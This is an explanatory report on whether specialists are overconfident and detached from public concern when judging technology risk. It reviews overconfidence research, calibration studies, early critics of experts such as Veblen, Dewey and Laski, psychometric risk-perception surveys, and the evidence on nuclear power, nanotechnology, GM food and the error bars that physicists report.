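# Expert Overconfidence and the Gap from Public Concern in Judging Technology Risk

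## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Nuclear power is the best-known case of specialists and the public disagreeing about how dangerous a technology is. In the 1960s engineers and governments promoted it as clean and safe, but much of the public came to fear both slow damage to the environment and a sudden disaster that would leave land uninhabitable. Officials asked why people feared something that scientists had declared safe. The early answer was that people exaggerated the danger because they lacked the facts, and that information would correct this. Social scientists call this view the deficit model. The study of how people judge the character and severity of dangers, known as risk perception, grew out of such disagreements.

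A rival explanation puts at least some of the fault with the specialists. Sociologists and psychologists have argued that the way modern societies organise expert work makes experts too sure of their estimates and puts them out of touch with what other people fear. They point to specialisation, the narrowing of a person's training and work to one part of a subject; to professional stratification, the ranking of people and kinds of work within a profession by prestige, pay and influence; and to the division of labour, which splits a task among people or organisations, none of whom sees the whole. The argument runs as a chain:

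1. The organisation of expert work raises experts' confidence above their accuracy.
2. It also reduces their contact with the public's concerns, so that they do not know these concerns or dismiss them (public detachment).
3. Decisions about risk get worse as a result.

Each step of the claim could be true without the others. A physicist may judge the risk of a reactor accurately, and know how uncertain her estimate is, without knowing what worries the people who live nearby. Another expert may share those worries but still state failure rates more precisely than anyone could know them. Even when experts have both faults, decisions may still be sound if a regulator adds wide safety margins and holds hearings. The overconfident people may also not be the ones who know most. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed a "certainty trough", in which people who use or promote a technology are less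 uncertain about it than either its makers or outsiders.

### Risk, experts and calibration

Engineers usually define risk as probability multiplied by harm. A plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people causes an expected 0.1 deaths a year. So does a machine with a 1 in 10 chance each year of killing one worker. By this definition the two risks are equal, and anyone who fears the plant more is mistaken.

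In a broader sense, a risk is a threat to something people value, such as their health, their home, a say in what happens to them, or fair treatment. The psychometric paradigm, in which researchers ask people to rate many hazards on many scales, uses this broader sense. A resident may accept the figure of 0.1 deaths a year and still object to the plant because one accident could destroy the town, or because nobody asked her. She and the engineer then disagree about the risk even though both have their facts right.

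In this report, an expert is a person whose training and work give them knowledge of a technology that lay people lack. The definition doesn't require a record of good judgement, because counting only accurate forecasters as experts would exclude overconfident experts by definition.

Calibration is the match between stated probability and observed frequency. Suppose an engineer inspects 50 pumps and gives each a 90% chance of lasting the year. If she is well calibrated, about 45 will last. If only 35 do, or 70%, she was overconfident by 20 percentage points. Calibration measures how accurately people judge the extent of their own knowledge, so someone who knows very little can still be well calibrated. A colleague who gave every pump a 70% chance would have been perfectly calibrated on the same set, although he could not tell a good pump from a bad one.

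The test is hard to run for rare disasters. If an engineer puts the chance of a serious accident at 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and 500 reactor-years pass without one, the record fits her estimate. It also fits an estimate ten times higher, because at 1 in 1,000 the chance of seeing no accident in that time would still be 61%. An expert can therefore be badly overconfident about the events the public fears most and go for decades without a correction.

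### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three things that psychologists have called "overconfidence." Overestimation is thinking one has done better than one has, as when a student believes he got five answers right on a ten-item quiz but got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high among others, as when a student thinks her score was the best in the class although half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate, which shows up as ranges that are too narrow or probabilities that are too extreme. Researchers typically test for it by asking people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and to give a range they are 90% sure contains it. These ranges contain the true answer less than half the time.

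About 64% of the empirical studies that Moore and Healy found had examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement. Many had conflated two of these. In the most common method, people choose between two answers (is absinthe a liqueur or a precious stone?) and state the probability that they chose correctly. Someone who says 95% but is right far less often has both overrated their performance (overestimation) and been too certain of their knowledge (overprecision), and researchers can't separate the two with this method.

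The difference matters because overestimation and overplacement tend to move in opposite directions. On hard tasks people overestimate their own scores and yet believe that they did worse than others; on easy tasks they underestimate their scores and believe that they did better than others. Moore and Healy explain this without supposing any vanity. A person who has just finished a quiz has a rough feeling about her score, and she sensibly blends it with what she expected beforehand:

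expected own score = α × prior expectation + (1 − α) × feeling about the score

Here α lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the feeling is less reliable. She knows even less about other people's scores, so her guess about them stays even closer to the prior expectation.

In an invented example, everyone expects a score of 5, and α is one third for a person's own score and two thirds for other people's. The quiz is hard, and everyone scores 2. The quiz-taker's feeling is accurate on average, so here it is also 2. She guesses 3 for herself and 4 for everyone else, so she overestimates her own score but wrongly ranks herself below the others. If the quiz is easy and everyone scores 8, she guesses 7 for herself and 6 for the others, so she underestimates her own score and wrongly ranks herself above them.

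Estimating the danger of a new technology is hard. On this account, specialists could overestimate their own accuracy without thinking themselves better than their colleagues, and part of the overestimate would come from a reasonable use of poor information. If experts overestimate their performance on hard problems, that is therefore weak evidence that their profession has damaged their judgement.

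Overprecision is the form that bears most directly on risk estimates, since these usually come as probabilities or ranges. It is also the most persistent. Asking the question differently changes how much too narrow people's ranges are, but Moore and Healy report that it does not make them too wide. Being overconfident in this sense does not mean being complacent, since a toxicologist can be far too sure that a chemical is dangerous. Ordinary people answering general-knowledge questions are overprecise too. To support the claim about experts, a study therefore has to show that specialisation, rank or the division of labour makes overprecision worse, or that experts overcome less of it than their knowledge should allow.

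### Why disagreement proves little

A gap between experts and the public does not by itself show that either group has misjudged the risk, or which one has, because different combinations of expert and public judgments could produce the same gap.

| | Public agrees with the experts | Public disagrees with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts are right** | No gap, and both are right | A gap, and the public is mistaken |
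| **Experts are wrong** | No gap, and both are mistaken | A gap, and the public may be right or may be wrong in a different way |

Suppose that engineers put the yearly chance of a dam failing at 1 in 10,000, and the people living below it put the chance at 1 in 100. The gap between these estimates is the same whatever the true chance is. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the residents are wrong. If it is 1 in 100, the engineers are wrong. If it is 1 in 1,000, both are wrong by a factor of ten, in opposite directions. Now suppose that the engineers run an information campaign that persuades the residents to accept their figure. This closes the gap without making the dam any less likely to fail or showing that the engineers' figure is right.

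The table also leaves out confidence. An expert who is right about one dam may still be overconfident across a hundred, and a year without a failure is likely under all three figures. To show overconfidence, a researcher needs many judgements, each with a stated probability or range, and the actual outcomes to compare them with. A survey that records only how worried each group is doesn't provide these, even if it finds a large difference between the groups.

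### The first statements

The first critics of experts argued from history, the psychology of habit and their own acquaintance with specialists, because they had no such data. They did not all make the same criticism.

The phrase most often quoted on this subject is "trained incapacity", from the American economist Thorstein Veblen. The sociologist Robert Stallings said in a 2003 address that he had searched Veblen's works and could not find it. Wais, in *Trained Incapacity*, traces it to page 347 of *The Instinct of Workmanship and the Industrial Arts* (1914) and explains the reasoning. Veblen argued that people's habitual activities determine what they can easily think, and that people come to regard whatever fits their habits as right and good. In his view, businessmen spend their days valuing things in money and so lose the ability to see what industry as a whole requires. Factory workers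 lose this ability too, but to a lesser degree, because their work ties them less strictly to money values. In a later book, Veblen complained that business schools' specialised teaching made students more effective in their own line while widening their "field of ignorance".

Veblen hedged the point more than later users of the phrase. He allowed that the trouble might come chiefly from a habitual and respectable disregard of everything except money, rather than from incapacity. The distinction is still useful because people who cannot see a danger need different training, while those who see it and disregard it need different incentives. His target was also different, since he was writing about business and, in *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), looked to engineers as the people who might run industry better. Wais shows that the literary theorist Kenneth Burke extended the idea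 to everyone, defining it as the state in which "one's very abilities can function as blindnesses". Burke's example was chickens that have learned to come to a bell for food and come just as promptly when the bell means punishment.

Veblen described a failure to notice, and the Spanish philosopher Ortega y Gasset added confidence to the account in *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930). In his chapter on the "barbarism of specialisation", he wrote that a scientist who has discovered a new fact must feel "power and self-assurance". The feeling is partly justified, because the scientist does know his own small portion of the universe. He is ignorant of everything else, but he does not behave as ignorant people do. Ortega y Gasset called him a "learned ignoramus" who carries into every other subject the manner of a man used to being right. He holds crude opinions forcefully in politics, art and the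 other sciences, and refuses to accept that those fields have specialists of their own. Ortega y Gasset blamed the training, which had made the specialist "hermetic and self-satisfied" and left him wanting to dominate outside his field.

The claim is that experts are overconfident outside their own subject. It applies when an estimate needs several kinds of knowledge, as when a metallurgist assessing a pipe must also judge how tired operators will behave at night. It gives no reason to doubt the metallurgist's estimate of how fast the pipe will crack, and Ortega accepts that experts have that kind of knowledge. However, Ortega is only inferring what a discoverer "must" feel. A scientist who has seen many promising results fail might just as easily become cautious.

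The American philosopher John Dewey approached the problem as a question about democracy, and he was answering the journalist Walter Lippmann. Lippmann's *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925) attacked the belief that ordinary citizens can hold informed opinions on every public question. The private citizen, he wrote, feels like "a deaf spectator in the back row", aware that the play affects him but unable to follow it. Modern affairs were too many and too distant for him. Lippmann wanted trained staffs to collect and order the facts for those who had to act, and he left the public a much smaller role. His case for experts addressed a real difficulty, since citizens lack time and information however much one trusts them.

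Dewey accepted much of Lippmann's diagnosis and acknowledged his debt to him in a note. Still, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy* describes *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) as a defence of participatory democracy against sceptics such as Lippmann. Dewey opposed government by experts, a stronger proposal than Lippmann's, for several reasons. If the masses were as ignorant and unstable as its supporters supposed, they would be even less fit to submit quietly to intellectuals than to share in government. He also argued that expertise is easiest to acquire in technical matters, where somebody has already settled the aims of policy.

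Dewey's main objection was that the more experts become a separate class, the more they lose knowledge of the needs they are supposed to serve. The person who wears the shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to fix it. Voting and public debate matter because they force such troubles into the open. Dewey therefore wanted experts to discover facts and make them known, and the public to judge how those facts bear on common concerns.

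Dewey's argument supports the claim about experts' detachment from public concern, but it doesn't require experts to be overconfident. A modest shoemaker who never meets his customers can still make shoes that pinch. The argument also assumes that the public would judge well if it had the facts. Dewey admitted that he could not test this, writing that there was no way of telling how good the public's judgement might be until open inquiry replaced secrecy and propaganda.

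The British political theorist Harold Laski combined the two complaints in *The Limitations of the Expert*, published in Harper's Magazine in December 1930 and as a Fabian Society pamphlet in 1931. *Harold Laski on Experts and Expertise*, on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, collects his main charges. On confidence, Laski thought that immersion in a routine makes experts inflexible at the edges of their subject. In his view, they discount experience that does not match their own and resist views put in unfamiliar terms, and every expert group has a "caste-spirit" that inclines it to deny that truth may lie outside its borders. On detachment, he wrote that the expert "rarely understands the plain man". In other passages, which Joseph Davis quotes in The New Atlantis' *Invaluable Servants, Impossible Masters*, Laski says this distance grows because specialists become impatient at having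 to explain themselves, then condescending, and come to expect people to accept their conclusions without persuasion.

Laski comes closest to stating the whole chain, since he also held that these habits make the expert "of dubious value when he is in supreme command of a situation". He still wanted governments to consult experts at every stage of making policy, but he reserved the final judgement for the statesman, who has to combine their separate findings into a policy. Administrative Law Matters finds some of the charges hyperbolic and reads the essay as an attack on the veneration of experts rather than on expertise. That seems fair. Laski gives no way to tell an expert who rejects a new idea out of caste-spirit from one who rejects it because it is wrong, and most new ideas in any field are wrong.

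One of his arguments avoids this difficulty. He wrote that any judgement that is not purely factual brings with it a scheme of values "which has no special validity about it". The engineers who put the dam's chance of failure at 1 in 10,000 may be both right and perfectly calibrated, but their knowledge of dams does not settle whether the people below should have to live with that chance.

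## Do experts and the public judge technology risk differently?

In the 1970s, psychologists began to measure what specialists and lay people believed about risk. The best-known comparison is by Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein of Decision Research, a research institute in Oregon. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), they asked four groups of Americans to judge the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from nuclear power and pesticides to swimming and home appliances. Three groups were lay people: members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), college students, and members of the Active Club (a community-service organisation for business and professional people). The fourth was 15 people who assessed risks for their work.

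### How the psychometric paradigm works

The researchers first asked participants to judge each hazard's overall risk, meaning the risk of dying from it across US society. Participants ranked the 30 hazards by risk, gave the least risky one a 10 and rated the others against it, so a rating of 200 meant a hazard was twenty times as risky as the least risky one.

Participants also rated every hazard on nine scales: whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it kills immediately or later, how well the people exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, how much people can control it, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

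Averaging a group's answers gave each hazard a score on nine scales, many of which overlapped. For example, people tended to describe voluntary risks as familiar and controllable too. Factor analysis replaces overlapping scales with a few underlying dimensions, called factors. It uses the correlation between each pair of scales across the 30 hazards to find the weighted combination of scales that accounts for the most variation between hazards. It then finds another combination, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation. Finally, the researchers rotate the factors until each scale belongs mainly to one of them, which makes the factors easier to interpret. Two factors were enough to represent the nine scales, and they looked the same in all four groups.

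Slovic's 1987 Science article *Perception of Risk* presents a larger version with 81 hazards and 18 characteristics. He named one factor "dread". Hazards score high on it if people see them as uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and unfair in how they distribute risks and benefits. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power scored highest. He named the other factor "unknown". Hazards score high on it if people cannot observe them, they are new, science understands them poorly, or their harm comes late, as with many chemicals. Bicycles score low on both. For lay people, dread matters more than the unknown factor. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier they judge it and the more strictly they want government to regulate it.

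### First place and twentieth place

The 1987 article also made the rankings from the original 30-hazard study famous. Here are seven of the hazards, with 1 as the riskiest.

| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Pesticides | 9 | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
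| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts ranked nuclear power and mountain climbing lower in risk than any lay group did, but they ranked X-rays and swimming higher. The lay groups also disagreed with each other. On pesticides, the students and the Active Club were further apart than either was from the experts.

The researchers found technical estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the 30 hazards. The experts' average ratings followed these estimates closely, with a correlation of 0.92 (1 would be a perfect match). The lay groups' correlations were between 0.50 and 0.62. The researchers concluded that most experts had taken "risk" to mean yearly deaths.

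Lay people had a broader idea of risk. The researchers could predict the League members' and students' risk ratings almost perfectly from their ratings of dread and of the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, together with their estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one. None of the nine characteristics predicted the experts' risk ratings. Yet when asked directly about these characteristics, the experts described the hazards much as lay people did. They agreed that the risks of nuclear power were involuntary and potentially catastrophic, but this didn't affect their risk ratings.

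League members and students thought that nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than any of the other 29 hazards, but they still ranked it the riskiest because they were worried about a disastrous year. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to cause more than 10,000 deaths if the following year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a US government analysis from 1975, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 early deaths, not counting later cancers. It put the odds against such an accident in the following year, with 100 reactors running, at about 2,000,000 to 1.

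The experts' ranking of nuclear power in 20th place is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The 15 experts included a geographer, an economist, a lawyer, a biochemist and a regulator of hazardous materials. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, doubt that such a group could have had real expertise in mountain climbing, spray cans and nuclear power alike. The experts' ranking is the view of general risk assessors, who may have known the published death estimates, and it doesn't represent the views of people who build or run reactors.

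Death figures are also a less independent check on experts' judgments for nuclear power than for cars. Researchers can count road deaths, but the figure for reactors came from experts' own calculations about accidents that had not happened, so experts' agreement with it may show only that they agree with each other.

### What the critics found

In *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed all nine studies that had compared expert and lay judgements of risk up to 2001. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or that they judge it more accurately.

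Rowe and Wright's claim about accuracy is stronger than their claim about difference, because only the study with 15 experts had compared anyone's risk judgements with actual death figures, whereas most of the nine studies did report differences. Toxicologists, nuclear scientists, computer scientists and specialists in water ecology generally saw less risk than lay people did. Managers in North Sea oil and gas production and political risk analysts were the exceptions, and gave answers close to those of lay people. Rowe and Wright argue that expertise may not have caused the differences, because the expert and lay samples also differed in sex, age, education and other respects. The studies therefore provide decent evidence that experts and lay people answer differently, but much weaker evidence that expert knowledge is the reason.

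The 15 experts don't fit well even with this literature, because they rated 26 of the 30 hazards higher than every lay group did, whereas experts in the later studies usually gave lower ratings than lay people. The scale may explain much of this. Everyone gave their least risky item a 10, so a person who judges risk by yearly deaths would need very large numbers for smoking and cars. The experts did use a much wider range of numbers than the lay groups, so they could rate most hazards higher and still rank nuclear power 20th.

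Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, tried to run a fairer test. They compared university students with life insurance underwriters, whose job is to judge how likely applicants are to die. They asked both groups how often people die from various conditions, and how often people who have a condition die from it, without using the word "risk".

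Both groups ranked the conditions roughly correctly, and both overestimated the chances of death. When they estimated these chances directly, the students did no worse than the underwriters. The researchers also presented the conditions in pairs and asked how many times deadlier one was than the other. The underwriters did significantly better on this task, but both groups underestimated the ratios. In their later chapter, Wright and colleagues blame a lack of feedback. Insurance companies assess trainee underwriters by how closely they agree with their seniors, and a company may need 20 years to find out that it should have refused someone insurance.

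The underwriters' result is a good reason not to assume that professional experience makes people accurate. But it is weaker evidence about engineers or toxicologists, because estimating national death rates is unusual work even for an underwriter.

Experts showed a clearer advantage in another fairer test. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) compared 36 experienced helicopter pilots with 28 trainees. All were Turkish men who had attended the same military academy and aviation school, so sex, nationality and schooling could not explain any difference. The experienced pilots averaged 2,412 flying hours and the trainees 55. Both groups rated the riskiness of 13 incidents from 0 to 100. The experienced pilots gave significantly lower ratings to five of them, including electrical failures (30 against 50) and bird strikes (30 against 46). Their ratings also followed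 the true relative frequencies of the incidents more closely.

This is evidence that a lower rating can be a better one. However, the comparison was with trainees rather than the public, and the pilots were about 11 years older. Frequency is also an incomplete measure of risk. A trainee who gives rotor blade failure a high score because it is likely to kill everyone on board is not mistaken, even if it rarely happens.

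Thomson and colleagues also found that pilots with more flying hours chose riskier options in hypothetical scenarios. They suggest that overconfidence may be the reason, but they didn't test this. A pilot with 2,000 hours may instead choose an option because he has the skill to handle it, even though it would be reckless for a beginner.

Ebert and Durbach (2022) found a similar combination among skiers. Experienced skiers gave lower danger ratings than non-skiers, but their ratings depended more on an activity's fatality rate and the participant's competence, and less on whether the participant was taking part for charity, which does not affect the chance of dying.

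The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg criticised the psychometric model and the usual picture of experts. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), he argues that the model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained, that novelty matters little, and that researchers have measured dread badly.

Averaging can make such a model look stronger than it is. Suppose three people score their dread of a reactor at 5, 6 and 7 and rate its risk at 70, 60 and 50. They score their dread of bicycles at 1, 2 and 3 and rate the risk at 30, 20 and 10. On average, the reactor gets 6 for dread and 60 for risk, and bicycles get 2 and 20, so dread and risk seem to rise together. But for each hazard, the person with the most dread rates the risk lowest. A researcher can learn from average scores which hazards people fear more and still not know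 why one person fears a reactor and her neighbour does not.

Sjöberg reports that experts perceive risk much as the public does, in both structure and level, except when they assess risks they are responsible for managing. They then judge the risk to be drastically smaller than the public does. CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018) describes an example from his work with Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg. Experts on nuclear waste and radiation judged all the risks of nuclear technology to be low, but judged radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses, to be as risky as the public did. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012), most radiation experts see more risk in radon and medical X-rays than the public does.

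This pattern could arise because experts play down the dangers they are responsible for. It could also arise because they know their subject, since the Environmental Protection Agency attributes about 21,000 US lung cancer deaths a year to radon. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare experts who have the same knowledge of a hazard but different responsibility for it.

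### Sex, education and status

Expert samples usually contain a higher share of men and graduates than the public does. Thomson and colleagues cite a Dutch study of the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 arrived. In that study, 93% of the experts were men and 88% were highly educated, compared with 63% and 41% of the lay people. The experts were also ten years younger on average.

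A difference in the share of men can by itself create a gap between experts' and the public's ratings. Suppose that men rate a hazard at 40 and women rate it at 60, whether or not they are experts. With the Dutch proportions of men and women, the experts' average would be 41.4 and the public's 47.4, a gap of six points even though expertise had no effect.

Men and women often rate risks differently, but sex explains only part of the difference. For *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (1994), James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz surveyed 1,512 Americans about 25 hazards. White men gave lower risk ratings than white women, non-white men and non-white women, a pattern that became known as the "white male effect". Most of the effect came from the roughly 30% of white men who judged the risks to be extremely low. These men had more education, higher incomes, more conservative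 politics and more trust in institutions and authorities than the other respondents.

Non-white men did not share white men's lower perception of risk, which a biological difference between men and women can't explain. Slovic and his colleagues suggested that white men may see less risk because they have more control over technologies and benefit more from them. If so, many comparisons of experts and the public may partly measure social position, because technical professions recruit heavily from white men. Richard Barke, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Slovic found in *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (1997) that female scientists saw more risk in nuclear technologies than male scientists did, so scientific training does not remove the difference between men and women.

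In *Dead Reckoning*, Hakes and Viscusi asked almost 500 people about causes of death and found that better-educated people had more accurate beliefs. An expert group could therefore answer such questions more accurately than the public because of its general education rather than its specialist knowledge.

Matching the groups on education also has a drawback, because education is part of what makes someone an expert. Comparing toxicologists with equally educated historians would isolate the effect of knowing toxicology, but it would not measure the gap between toxicologists and the public they advise.

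### Four explanations for a gap

Lay people get many facts about danger wrong. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters judged how often people die from 41 causes. They knew roughly which causes were common and which were rare, but they thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. They also thought homicide killed as many people as stroke, when stroke killed about 11 times as many. Newspapers had a similar slant, with about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease. The researchers note that newspapers may shape what readers believe, or editors may print what readers already care about.

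According to the deficit model, the public worries about technology because it lacks facts, so people who know more science should view technology more favourably. Nick Allum and colleagues (2008) tested this prediction in *Science Knowledge and Attitudes across Cultures* by combining 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries. People who knew more scientific facts did have more positive attitudes to science, but the correlation was only about 0.08. Squaring that correlation shows that less than 1% of the variation in attitudes was associated with differences in knowledge. The relationship varied little between countries but a good deal between fields of science.

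The deficit model is therefore a poor general explanation of public worry, but the result doesn't show that facts never matter. General science questions may not measure the knowledge relevant to a particular hazard. Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues (2019) taught students the science behind genetically modified food for five weeks, and the students' attitudes to such food became more positive.

Information meant to reassure people can also alarm them. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer defending a plan to bury nuclear waste in a salt bed. The engineer goes through every way the waste could escape and explains why each is improbable. A listener may come away thinking she had never realised so many things could go wrong.

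**Different meanings of "risk".** Two groups can accept the same death figure and still disagree about the risk, like the engineer and the resident near the plant. The League members and students are good evidence of this, since they ranked nuclear power as the riskiest but gave it the lowest yearly death toll. The underwriter study is also consistent with this. Its researchers asked about deaths without using the word "risk" and found only small differences between experts and lay people, although they used different people and hazards from the earlier study.

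Different definitions of "risk" can't fully explain the gap between experts and the public on nuclear power. Someone who expects 100,000 deaths in a disastrous year disagrees with the Reactor Safety Study about how much harm a reactor can do, however she defines "risk".

**Different values.** Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues developed the theory of cultural cognition, which holds that people tend to form beliefs about danger that fit their groups' values. The researchers place people on two scales, one from hierarchical (people should have authority according to their rank) to egalitarian, and the other from individualist to communitarian. In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007), a study of about 1,800 Americans, they traced the white male effect for environmental dangers to white men with hierarchical and individualist values. They argue that these men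 owe much of their status to industry and commerce, so a claim that industry is dangerous threatens their standing.

In 2012, Kahan and other colleagues published a harder test of the deficit model. If ignorance caused the disagreement over climate change, people with opposing values should disagree less when they know more science and are better with numbers. Among 1,540 American adults, those who scored higher on these measures were more divided. Egalitarian communitarians with high scores worried more about climate change than those with low scores, while hierarchical individualists with high scores worried less.

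This explains disagreement among lay people better than it explains a gap between experts and the public. It can explain that gap only if experts as a group hold different values from the public, which the psychometric studies did not measure. Some evidence suggests that experts' answers depend on more than technical knowledge. Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic, in *Intuitive toxicology* (1992), found differences between toxicologists in industry, universities and government. Employers may change their scientists' views, or scientists may choose employers who share them. Toxicologists were also sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on human health, so there was no single expert view to compare with the public's on this central question in their field.

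Experts and the public differ in how much they trust institutions. Most people can't check a reactor's safety analysis, so they have to decide whether to believe the people who produced it. Experts know these people and their methods, and may trust them for good reasons or out of loyalty. Slovic and colleagues point out that the public had reasons for doubt, since doctors had irradiated enlarged tonsils and officials had let people watch atomic bomb tests from close range. In *Risk Perception and Credibility of Risk Communication*, Sjöberg (1992) adds that open disagreement among experts makes the public more sceptical.

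Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich (2000) found that trust in the authorities was associated with lower perceived risk for hazards that people knew little about, but not for hazards they knew well. Sjöberg (2006) argues that trust in institutions has only a marginal influence, and that trust in the science matters more. A person may think a company's engineers are honest and still doubt that anyone knows enough to predict how buried waste will behave in 10,000 years. The correlation between trust and perceived risk can also arise because people who already fear a technology have a reason to distrust those who promote it.

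### When scientists worried more, and when the evidence favoured them

Scientists worried more than the public about some risks of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, which reverses the usual gap. *Scientists Worry about Some Risks More than the Public* (Dietram Scheufele and colleagues, 2007) reports surveys of 363 leading American nanotechnology scientists and engineers and 1,015 members of the public. About 30% of the scientists were concerned that the technology might cause new health problems, compared with about 20% of the public. About 20% of the scientists and 15% of the public were concerned about new kinds of pollution, though chance could account for much of this difference. The public worried more than the scientists about the loss of privacy and jobs.

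The surveyed scientists, who worked with these materials, were still more optimistic than the public about the benefits, but they took seriously some hazards that most of the public had not heard of. That is hard to reconcile with a general rule that specialists are complacent. The survey doesn't show that the scientists were right, since in 2007 there was little evidence about the long-term health effects of many of these materials.

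The public was probably calm about nanotechnology partly because it was unfamiliar. In 2009 Kahan and colleagues reported an experiment with more than 1,800 Americans, most of whom knew little or nothing about it. People with different values had similar views of the technology if they received no information, but their views diverged if they read a balanced account of its possible risks and benefits.

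The evidence supports the experts' view that genetically modified food is safe to eat. When the Pew Research Center asked about this in 2014, 88% of scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science said it was safe, compared with 37% of American adults. Most of these scientists worked in fields other than plant genetics, so the 88% measures scientific opinion in general and is little guide to what plant geneticists think.

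Better evidence comes from *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a research review by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The committee found no substantiated evidence that the approved crops on the market carried greater risks to human health than conventional ones. It examined animal feeding studies and the composition of the foods. It also compared disease trends in the United States and Canada with those in western Europe, where people had eaten far less genetically engineered food, and found no sign of harm in rates of cancer, obesity, kidney disease or food allergies. The committee acknowledged that small or slow effects are hard to detect, and its finding does not cover crops yet to be developed. A shopper may accept the finding and still object to the control that a few companies have over seeds.

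Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2019) tested American adults' scientific knowledge and asked them to rate how well they understood genetically modified food. The most extreme opponents of the technology scored lowest on the test but rated their own understanding highest.

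## How well do experts know the limits of their own risk estimates?

An expert's estimate can be closer to the truth than the public's even if the expert doesn't know how far off it might be. Researchers have tested whether physicists, engineers, political commentators and other experts know how large the errors in their own estimates might be.

### How a calibration test works

Suppose a toxicologist estimates the lethal dose of 40 chemicals, giving for each a range that she thinks has a 90% chance of containing the measured dose. If she is well calibrated, about 36 of her ranges will contain it. If 12 miss, her hit rate is 70% and her ranges were too narrow. This is unlikely to be bad luck, because a well-calibrated person would miss 12 or more out of 40 less than once in a thousand tests. With only ten chemicals, a 70% hit rate would be weak evidence that her ranges were too narrow, since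 a well-calibrated person misses three or more out of ten about 7% of the time.

The toxicologist could reach a hit rate of exactly 90% by giving 36 ranges too wide to miss and four absurd ones. So researchers also look at how narrow the ranges are and how close their midpoints come to the truth.

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, note that most studies of interval estimates tested students on facts they had no reason to know, so the low hit rates might not carry over to experts. But when other researchers asked professionals in advertising, petroleum and money management about their own fields, the professionals' 90% and 95% ranges typically contained the right figure only 40% to 60% of the time. Auditors estimating account balances did far better, with 98% ranges that contained the right figure 93% of the time. The researchers had trained the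 auditors in the method beforehand, so auditing experience may not explain the better results.

### Error bars in physics

Physicists publish their measurements with error bars, so more than a century of journal articles can be used to check how well they judge their own uncertainty. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared old measurements and recommended values of fundamental constants with later, better ones and found that the reported uncertainties were consistently too small.

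The speed of light is the best-known case of experts underestimating their own error. According to *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft from the US Climate Change Science Program, the error bar on the recommended value excluded today's value for about 25 years in the early twentieth century. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern figure is 299,792, which differs from his by four times his stated error. Measurements from the preceding years had clustered around his figure. One explanation is that physicists search for mistakes until they get the result they expect.

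A single miss is weak evidence, since an error bar of this kind should miss about a third of the time. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) analyzed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in physics, medicine and other fields. He took pairs of measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference between them by their combined uncertainty. If one laboratory reports 100 ± 3 and another reports 110 ± 4, the difference is 10 and the combined uncertainty is 5 (the square root of 3² + 4²), so they disagree by two units. The first row of the table gives the share of pairs that should disagree by that much if errors follow the usual bell curve and scientists have judged their uncertainties correctly.

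| | More than 1 unit | More than 2 units | More than 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 32% | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Nuclear physics | 38% | 16% | 3.3% |
| Particle physics | 41% | 16% | 2.4% |
| Medicine | 47% | 18% | 2.0% |
| Physical constants | 42% | 22% | 7.8% |
| Laboratories comparing results on the same item | 58% | 35% | 12% |

In nuclear physics, small disagreements are only slightly more common than they should be, but disagreements of more than five units are tens of thousands of times too common. Nuclear physicists thus judge the likelihood of ordinary errors fairly well but greatly underestimate the likelihood of large ones. This is a bad sign for risk analysis, because estimates of disaster risk depend on large errors.

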